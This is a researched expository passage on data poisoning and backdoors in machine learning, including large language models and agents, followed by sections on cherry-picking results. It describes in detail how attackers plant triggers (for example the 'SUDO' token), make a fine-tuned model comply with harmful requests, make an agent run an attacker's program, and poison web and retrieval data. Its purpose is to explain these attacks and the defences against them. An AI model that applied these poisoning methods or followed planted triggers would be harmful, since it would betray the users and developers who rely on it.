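Here θ₁ is the starting point, η is the step size, gⱼ is the gradient for batch j (the direction in which its loss rises fastest), and Hⱼ is the rate at which that gradient changes. The first sum is the same for any order of the batches, but the second pairs each batch with the ones before it, so whoever sets the order can change its value.

Their attacker trained a small network of his own on the same batches and used its errors to rank the examples from easy to hard. He then either put whole batches in that order or regrouped the individual examples. With the easiest first, the highest test accuracies were:

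| Dataset | Normal training | Batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 79.1% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same with 100 classes) | 75.6% | 54.0% | 20.5% |
| AG News (news articles) | 90.9% | 90.4% | 59.3% |

The figures in the last column come from the first pass, when the attacker only watched. Once the attacker began regrouping the data, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. Reordering whole batches barely affected the news classifier.

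A developer would notice damage on that scale, but probably not a backdoor. To create one, the attacker worked out how a batch of mislabelled images with a trigger would change the weights, then searched the genuine images for a batch that would change them in nearly the same way. He could choose which images to use and repeat them, so this went beyond reordering. With a flag-like pattern as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 69% to 91% of images in a white-box attack and 49% to 68% in a black-box one, depending on the batch size, compared with over 99% for ordinary poison. With nine white lines as the trigger, it never worked on more than 34% of images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

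The attacker needs control of the software or storage that delivers the data to the model, and someone with that much access can often do more damage in other ways. Still, inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack, because every image and label is genuine.

### Cleaning the training set

The simplest defence is to remove examples that do harm. Nelson and colleagues trained a small filter with and without each suspect message and rejected the message if it caused too many new errors on 50 others. This caught every dictionary attack message they tried and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack, because that attack harmed the filtering of a future email that wasn't among the 50. They also adjusted the filter's thresholds to the poisoned data, which kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but left almost all spam marked "unsure".

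Other defences look for unusual examples. Robust statistics helps by replacing averages with estimates that a few extreme values can't move far. Add one message of 98,568 words to 100 messages of 200 words each, and the average length rises to 1,174 while the median stays at 200. A defender can then easily spot the long message. The 20 prize messages would pass such a check, because each is ordinary in length and content. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which an attacker who controlled 3% of the training data cut accuracy by 11% despite strong defences.

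Backdoors can leave a trace in the features a network computes from its training data. The spectral signature method, from 2018, takes the features of all training examples in a class and finds the direction in which they vary most. Images with the same trigger share something the rest of the class lacks, so they tend to lie far out along that direction. The defender removes the most extreme examples and retrains. The method needs enough poisoned images to form a pattern, so it is unlikely to detect a single feature-collision image.

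*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a defence that detects feature collisions by checking whether an example's nearest neighbours in feature space share its label. A poisoned frog, for example, sits among aeroplanes, so its label differs from theirs. But an attacker who uses 50 poisons may surround the target with so many frogs that their nearest neighbours are other poisoned frogs with the same label. The defender then has to compare each example with more neighbours than the attacker has poisons nearby.

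Attackers have also made triggers harder to describe. A defender can block a fixed word, but in later attacks on text classifiers the trigger is a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many words.

### A guarantee from voting

Partitioning the training data guarantees a limit on the effect of each poisoned example, even if the defender can't recognise it. The defender splits the training set into parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on each example's content. He then trains one classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. A poisoned message lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

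Suppose 10,000 messages are split into 50 parts, and 35 of the 50 classifiers call a new message spam. An attacker needs to change ten votes to force a tie, so nine poisoned messages can't alter the result, whatever they contain. The same limit applies to an input with a trigger if the vote on it is equally lopsided.

Nine messages are less than 0.1% of the training set. Protection against that many would be enough for an attack like the single poisoned dog image, but the dictionary attack used 101 messages. Splitting the training set into more parts would allow a larger margin, but each classifier would learn from fewer messages and make more mistakes.

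### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these defences assume that the defender does the training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be impossible to detect in practice and give two ways to build one.

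One backdoor works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the model, which treats part of each application as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise, as with ordinary applications, the original classifier decides. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the model differs from an honest one. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor is hidden only from black-box testing, because someone who reads the model's code might notice the signature check.

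The other construction stays hidden even from an inspector with all the weights and training data. It applies to a network with one layer of cosines:

class = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training adjusts only the wᵢ. The gᵢ are random numbers, which an honest company draws from a normal distribution. A dishonest company chooses a secret key k and draws the gᵢ so that each gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the sum changes sign and the class flips. To find the backdoor, an inspector has to tell these gᵢ from numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which is why spectral methods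 fail too.

This attack does not poison any data. Even if the bank supplied the training set and demanded proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm, the backdoor would still be there unless the bank also controlled the random numbers.

The backdoor is hidden only from efficient inspectors, and one with unlimited computing power could find it. The second proof also covers only networks whose first layer stays random, whereas developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor could survive further training. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

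Even if the bank can't find the backdoor, it can get some protection by supplying the random numbers itself, or by adding noise to each application several times and averaging the answers. The noise must be larger than the change the key makes, but too much ruins the classifier. Retraining may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that a company can rewrite any network so that standard training leaves it unchanged.

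### What a poisoner cannot hide

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only supplies training examples is in a weaker position, because his model can't learn a rule for triggers that is too hard for a defender to learn. Suppose he trains a model on 10,000 examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger, and it then recognises triggers it has never seen. His training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with 10,000 labelled examples of his own can run the same procedure and get an equally good detector.

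Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. The models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did almost as well, at 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Attacker and defender both scored about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the models had memorised most of the training examples.

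He also tried the three kinds of text trigger designed to be hard to describe. The backdoors activated on 76% to 89% of inputs with the trigger, so poisoning still succeeds against fairly recent models. But they also activated on 9% to 18% of inputs without it, which a user would probably notice. The defender's detectors were about as accurate as the backdoors.

The proof doesn't cover poisons computed from a secret key, or a trainer who tampers with the weights or random numbers. It also assumes the defender has a representative set of triggered examples, which may be the hardest part to get. When the trigger required several phrases at once, an existing search tool found usable examples for up to eight phrases but mostly failed with ten. If the search fails, the examples have to come from people hired to attack the model, or from an attack that has already happened.

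## Poisoning models trained on web data

An attacker can poison a large language model by putting up a web page, much as he can poison a company's spam filter by sending it email. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. Many image models learn from captioned pictures that also come from the web. The pages and pictures number in the billions, too many for anyone to check by hand.

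Publishing a page doesn't guarantee that a developer will collect it, though. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a large literature had assumed an attacker could change the training set. They found two ways to change it without guessing which parts of the web a developer would use.

### Expired domains

LAION-400M is a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. Storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to hand out the images themselves, so the dataset is a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. The image at an address may have changed since the maintainers compiled the list. Domain names are rented, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put different images at the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are stored in the list.

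Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets of this kind in 2022. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in a dataset released that year to 6.48% in a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. The maintainers of COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile it, and on the day they released it, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

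The researchers then bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They sent back only error messages, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model to match pictures with text. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the aim was to make the model misclassify a chosen image, and more than 90% of the time when the aim was to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe.

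They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching two of the datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second method works on Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia offers developers periodic snapshots instead of letting them crawl the live site, and a snapshot permanently preserves whatever was on a page when the snapshot software copied it. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article.

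"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The researchers used records of past edits and made no edits themselves. About 32% of reversions had taken more than an hour, long enough for a well-timed edit to get into a Wikipedia snapshot before it was removed. For the other languages studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. An attacker would not reach these figures in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals, but an attack needs far fewer articles to work.

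*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a third route, in which an attacker uses software to post comments in the public discussion areas of other people's websites. A crawler that collects a page also collects its comments. The attacker does not need to buy domains or time the posts carefully.

### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now include a cryptographic hash for each image, which is a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, so users can discard images that no longer match their hashes. The researchers also added this check as an option to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

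The check discards a lot of data. One of the datasets listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, which changes the hashes, so a user who enforced the check would lose 1.8 million images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A looser hash would tolerate resizing, but an attacker can design a picture to match it.

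For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying moderators' corrections before releasing it. Moderators revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. Neither remedy suits a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderator to correct it.

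### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic (the company that makes the chatbot Claude) and other institutions reported that a few hundred documents could be enough to poison a large language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were fairly safe. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

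Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A backdoored model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be tested only after further training.

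They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The team had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger. They counted an average rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success, because it meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

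The table shows the main runs with 250 poisoned documents. The last column comes from the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, so its figures are approximate.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity near the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
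| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked at least as well on it. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data, for a full range of 6 to 260 billion tokens. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. They suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by more clean text.

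In a second experiment, the team tested a different behaviour, teaching a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same training batch, perhaps because training then made fewer separate adjustments in response to them.

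The count also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The team fitted a formula to the results, with n training examples of which k were poisoned:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives a k of about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so using this one for much larger datasets would be rash.

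An attacker may be limited more by the difficulty of getting any document into the training data than by the number of documents needed. Anthropic notes that getting a page in is the harder part, and that someone who can do so can make that page longer.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and this may remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the German-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They then simulated safety training with 2,000 German questions answered in English, and the backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero. This was an easy case for the defender, because the training examples targeted exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted. A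 developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples so precisely.

The team say they did not test whether their attack survives realistic safety training. They also don't know whether 250 documents would be enough for models larger than 13 billion parameters, or for behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish, such as writing insecure code.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor made an AI agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with up to 0.1% of the data poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent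 would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from someone who works there.

The backdoor survived all the later training. With the company name as the trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare string, it was 10.5% even for the largest. These rates are higher than they would be for a single try, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if any of them worked. On ordinary requests, the agents almost never ran the attacker's program, and they did about as well on capability tests as unpoisoned agents.

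This experiment doesn't confirm that 250 documents are enough for a dangerous backdoor. The 0.1% dose comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The lowest dose, 0.0005%, was much closer at about 500,000 tokens, and it still sometimes worked on the largest model. All three models also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the dose has to grow with the dataset.

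### Medical models

Medical language models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that pretraining is expensive, so clinical researchers often share models and adapt them to tasks such as summarising doctors' notes. A poisoned model could therefore end up in several hospitals' software. However, some clinical models train on patient records, which are harder for an outsider to reach than web pages.

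An attacker who wants to spread a false medical claim doesn't need a trigger, because he wants ordinary patients and doctors to see it. Without one, his task is probably harder in one respect, because false articles about a common drug have to compete with all the accurate ones. Similarly, it takes more poison to change the weight of a common word in a spam filter. An invented trigger appears in almost no clean documents, which is why 250 poisoned ones can determine what the model learns about it, so the 250-document result gives little idea of how many false articles it would take to change a model's medical advice.

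### Traits passed on through numbers

Developers also train models on text written by other models, and this text can carry traits that no reader would notice. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to Hughes in Live Science.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, leaving out the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat".

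Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the student starting with the same weights as the teacher. Learning to imitate the teacher's output on any subject then tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that most of the effect comes from a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens, and that it largely disappears if the student doesn't learn from those positions. The paper also cites work in which a backdoor passed from teacher to student this way. Inspecting the data would be unlikely to reveal such an attack, since the student's training text contains nothing suspicious.

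Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, because otherwise the patterns in the numbers would not correspond to the same trait in the student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size or architecture. If that result holds up, an attacker would not need a copy of the victim's base model.

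Nief and colleagues think that the effect is too fragile to be a reliable means of attack. They trace it to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r sets how many weights the method trains, and α scales the change. In their experiments on open models, the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that accompany every conversation. They fine-tuned one student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with instructions that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals when tested with the same instructions, and in 0.9% when tested with its usual instructions, which call it Qwen.

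Cloud and colleagues did find the effect reliably in several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned through the company's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning method, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains those results as well.

### Poisoning as protection

Some people poison data to protect their own work. Nightshade is a tool for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their pictures without permission. It alters pictures in ways that are hard to see but that make a generator trained on them respond wrongly to a particular prompt. A generator trained on enough poisoned pictures of dogs, for example, produces some other animal when asked for a dog. *Nightshade* (2023) presents the tool as a way to push developers towards licensing the pictures they use.

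Poisoning worked in the laboratory, but there seems to be no public evidence that it has damaged a commercial generator. Such evidence would be hard to get, because companies rarely disclose what they train on, and a developer who noticed the damage could return to an older copy of the data.

Developers may also be able to undo the changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a system called LightShed, which estimates what Nightshade added to a picture and subtracts it. LightShed also scores how likely it is that a picture has been altered. If a developer uses the score to exclude altered pictures, the artist's work still stays out of training, but she gains nothing if the developer cleans the pictures and trains on them.

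### Pages a chatbot reads when it answers

Many chatbots search the web when asked a question and add what they find to the prompt. A planted page can then change the answer without changing the model's weights. The attacker doesn't have to wait for a new model or worry about later training, but the page affects only questions for which the search still returns it.

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried this with a page on his own website that named him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the page took 20 minutes to write and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Germain says in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's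 AI* that a growing number of people use the same trick.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* compares Germain's method to the tricks that website owners use to rise in search results. It points out that his page had little competition because hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists. A false claim about a well-known product would have to outrank many other pages.

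Researchers have had similar success in controlled tests where the model looks up documents in a fixed collection. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites PoisonedRAG, an attack that planted five documents for each targeted question and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

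## Choosing test data to get the wanted result

A researcher can make a new method look good by running it many times, on many datasets and against many rivals, and publishing only the favorable results. This practice, called cherry-picking, differs from data poisoning in that it doesn't require tampering with the training data or the model. Every published number is correct, and another laboratory could reproduce it exactly. Cherry-picking works because scores vary for reasons unrelated to how good a method is.

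### The best of twenty runs

Training a neural network involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the network's initial weights and usually the order of the training examples. With a different seed, the same method gets a slightly different score.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average score of the best of N runs is then roughly:

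best of N ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

The chance that a run lands t standard deviations above the mean shrinks about as fast as e^(−t²/2). Among N runs, the best one should therefore be near the point where N × e^(−t²/2) = 1, and solving for t gives √(2 ln N). The formula describes how the gain grows, but it is too high for the numbers of runs that people really use:

| Runs | √(2 ln N) | True average gain, in standard deviations | Gain if σ is 0.5 points |
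|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.16 | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 1.6 points |

A researcher who tries 20 seeds and reports the best one gains about 0.9 points without improving her method. If an equally good rival method gets only one run, hers wins 20 times out of 21, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest. Most of the gain takes few runs, since going from 20 to 1,000 adds only another 0.7 points. The same arithmetic applies to a company that privately tests many versions of a chatbot on a public ranking and publishes the best.

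*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the gain on 1,965 datasets. For random forests, which combine the votes of many randomly grown decision trees, reporting the best seed raised the AUC by 0.012 with five seeds and by 0.026 with 100, which is 2.2 times as much, as the table predicts. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum like the spam filter's, gained nothing because its training reaches the same solution from any seed. In another experiment in the paper, the best of ten seeds gained 0.045, compared with 0.016 in this one, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the set-up.

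### When one seed decides the result

Picard's *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) noted that reporting a single run had become common in computer vision. Bethard's *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. One such use was fixing a single seed so that others could replicate the result, which doesn't show whether the result depended on a lucky seed.

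Bethard also argues that developers should search for a good random seed, as they would for any other setting. If a developer searches on the validation set and then tests the winner once, the test score fairly measures the network the customer gets. But it is a mistake to credit the method with a gain that came from the search.

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a simulation of "seed hacking", in which a researcher runs one method ten times and presents the best three runs as a new method. If the scores are normally distributed, those three average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. They also usually lie closer together than three random runs would, so picking them shrinks the error bars as well as raising the score, which is likely to reassure a reader who checks the error bars.

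A seed can even decide whether a method seems to work. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), one method of training a language model on its own answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. Another method raised it by at least 5.6 points with all three seeds, so seeds don't make every result doubtful.

*Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) compares a new method with a rival on several benchmarks. On one, where lower scores are better, the rival scored 956 and the new method averaged between 1,077 and 1,158, depending on a setting. None of nine seeds beat the rival. When the researchers combined the seeds in pairs, three of the 36 pairs beat it, and the best scored 893. They could have presented this as a success by reporting only the best pair, but they reported a loss because the average pair still did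 worse than the rival.

Rerunning the winner with fresh seeds usually exposes a lucky score. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), two automatic searches each picked three finalists using three seeds per task. When the finalists were rerun with ten fresh seeds, the scores of all three from one search fell by 0.10 to 0.18, as expected if they had won by luck, but the scores of all three from the other search rose by 0.02 to 0.11. The new seeds may have been easier or harder for particular candidates, so even a repeat run needs enough seeds to average out such differences.

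### Four datasets out of thirteen

Choosing datasets can change a result more than choosing seeds, because a method may really be better on some kinds of data. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a researcher can change a result this way. Forecasting methods predict the next values of a series, such as monthly sales or hourly temperatures. Papers that introduce a method typically test it on three to six datasets.

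Roque and colleagues ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 common datasets. Seven methods were classical, including one that repeats last season's value, and six were deep networks. They ranked the methods by a percentage error, which divides each mistake by the average of the forecast and the true value. A forecast of 110 when the true value is 90 has an error of 20 out of 100, or 20%. Then they went through the possible selections of datasets to see which methods could rank first.

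There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13. By picking the right four, a researcher could present six of the 13 methods (46%) as the best, and ten (77%) as among the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. With six datasets, 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. The paper's abstract says that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but the paper doesn't show the calculation.

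It was easier to make the newer methods look good by choosing datasets that favored them. Two of the deep networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A researcher could present Informer as the best method on as many as five datasets and TCN on as many as six. Across all the data, NHITS, another deep network, and ETS, a classical method, had the best typical ranks, and ETS's ranks varied less. But even ETS came 12th on one dataset, so a researcher could have made it look bad by choosing that dataset.

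These percentages describe what a determined researcher could achieve by choosing datasets. Roque and colleagues did not measure how often researchers do this, and they also count an accidental choice of unrepresentative datasets as cherry-picking. Their figures assume that the researcher must include all 13 methods, but in practice she also chooses which rival methods to include, which gives her more freedom.

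### A useless method that wins twenty times

In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), Dau, Bagnall and colleagues showed that a bad idea can look good. They maintain a collection of labelled series, such as heartbeats and leaf outlines, that researchers use to test classifiers. The standard baseline gives each test series the label of the most similar training series, measuring similarity by the ordinary point-by-point distance between them.

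A spoof report presented a new distance called FQT, which had a lower error rate than the ordinary distance on all 20 datasets in the report, by between 0.8 and 6.8 percentage points. The numbers were genuine. FQT stands for "First Quarter Truncation", and it is the ordinary distance calculated after throwing away the first quarter of every series. Across all 85 datasets then in the archive, FQT won by at least one percentage point on only 19, all of which were in the report. By that standard, it lost or drew on the other 66, and on one dataset its error rate was 23 points higher than the ordinary distance's.

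Dau and colleagues argue that many methods do a little better on a few datasets and much worse on most. A reader would probably be suspicious of a method that throws away data for no reason, but an author can make some of these methods sound plausible with enough mathematics. Dau and colleagues quote published papers that tested on 22 datasets, or on 48 of the 85, without giving a reason. They object that an outsider can't tell whether somebody chose the datasets before or after seeing the results, though they don't accuse anyone of anything.

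A significance test doesn't help much here. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, worked out how easily a method with no advantage can pass one. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the method has no real advantage, and researchers commonly accept a result when p is below 0.05. If a researcher can pick one dataset out of N, the chance that at least one gives her a significant result is:

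1 − (1 − 0.05)ᴺ

If a method has no real advantage and each dataset independently has a 5% chance of showing a significant one, the chance that at least one does is 64% for 20 datasets and 97% for 66. Requiring a researcher to report more datasets doesn't solve the problem if she picks those too. Suppose she has 100 datasets and reports the best 50. Even if the method has no advantage overall, its average advantage on those 50 will be about 0.8 standard deviations, and a test on 50 datasets needs only 0.23 for significance. Reporting the better half of a larger collection makes the false claim easier to support, because the average advantage stays at about 0.8 while the advantage needed for significance shrinks.

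Selecting datasets can also reverse a comparison on real data. Gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, generally beats logistic regression. On 66 datasets, logistic regression scored 0.13 lower on average, on a scale where 0 is the score for always guessing the most common class and 1 means no mistakes. On the five datasets that suited it best, logistic regression beat gradient boosting with a p-value of about 0.0026, low enough to count as statistically significant in most journals.

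### Weak opponents

A researcher can also make a method look better by comparing it with a weak alternative. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations describing fluid flow. Engineers have solved these equations numerically for decades, so a learned solver is useful mainly if it is faster. Of the 82 papers that compared speeds, 76 claimed that the learned solver was faster than a standard one, four reported that it was slower, and two had mixed or similar results.

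McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 winners against two rules. A fair comparison must be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and it must be against an efficient standard method. The first rule matters because a numerical solver divides space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a less accurate answer sooner. If a learned solver gives rough answers and the standard one runs on a fine grid, the learned one will look much faster, but the standard solver could also run hundreds of times faster on a coarse grid.

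Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the unfair comparisons with a stronger standard solver, which in nine cases was at least 100 times faster than the standard solver in the original paper. The stronger solver beat the learned solver in seven of the ten. They mostly chose highly cited papers on simple shapes, so this result may not hold for the other papers.

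Research on language models has the same problem. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out that researchers usually choose the competing models, run them and choose which benchmarks to report. They cite an attempt by Chandak and colleagues to confirm seven papers that claimed to improve models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The improvements disappeared because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than other people had. This can happen without intent to deceive. A model may score badly because of a prompt's wording, a limit on answer length, or a program that fails to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. Researchers have less reason to look for such faults when a rival's model scores badly than when their own does.

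### Choosing the explanation

Sometimes the wanted result is a statement about how a model makes its decisions. For example, a lender may want to claim that its model hardly uses age. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) examined how to get such a claim by picking a model with a convenient explanation. They used SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for each prediction among the input features.

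The trick works when features overlap. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. Then the models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ make identical predictions, but the first relies only on x₁, the second only on x₂ and the third on both equally. Someone who wants x₁ to look irrelevant can report the second. Real features rarely match exactly, but age overlaps with years of employment, and a model can often use one instead of the other with little loss of accuracy. If all the features are independent of one another, a model can't rely less on one and more on another without changing its accuracy.

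Sharma and colleagues trained an ordinary random forest on each of 23 datasets and noted its most important feature. They then used software to try many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, looking for a model that was at least as accurate as the forest but in which that feature was no longer among the top three. An expert could defend choosing any such model by pointing to its accuracy.

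They first searched the results of an hour's run of standard software and found no suitable model for about a third of the datasets. A search that aimed for both accuracy and the wanted explanation found one for 15 of those 23 datasets within an hour, including 14 in under six minutes. In a longer test, they spent 12 hours trying to reduce the credit given to each of 92 important features, and failed for 20 of them. On data about heart disease, the choice of model could reverse the apparent effect of a patient's height.

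An auditor who has the raw data can run a similar search and plot the explanations of all the accurate models. If the published explanation lies at the edge of the plot, someone may have deliberately searched for it. This is only grounds for suspicion, because the auditor may have searched a different range of models. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used the trick outside an experiment.

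### A fair sample of unfair decisions

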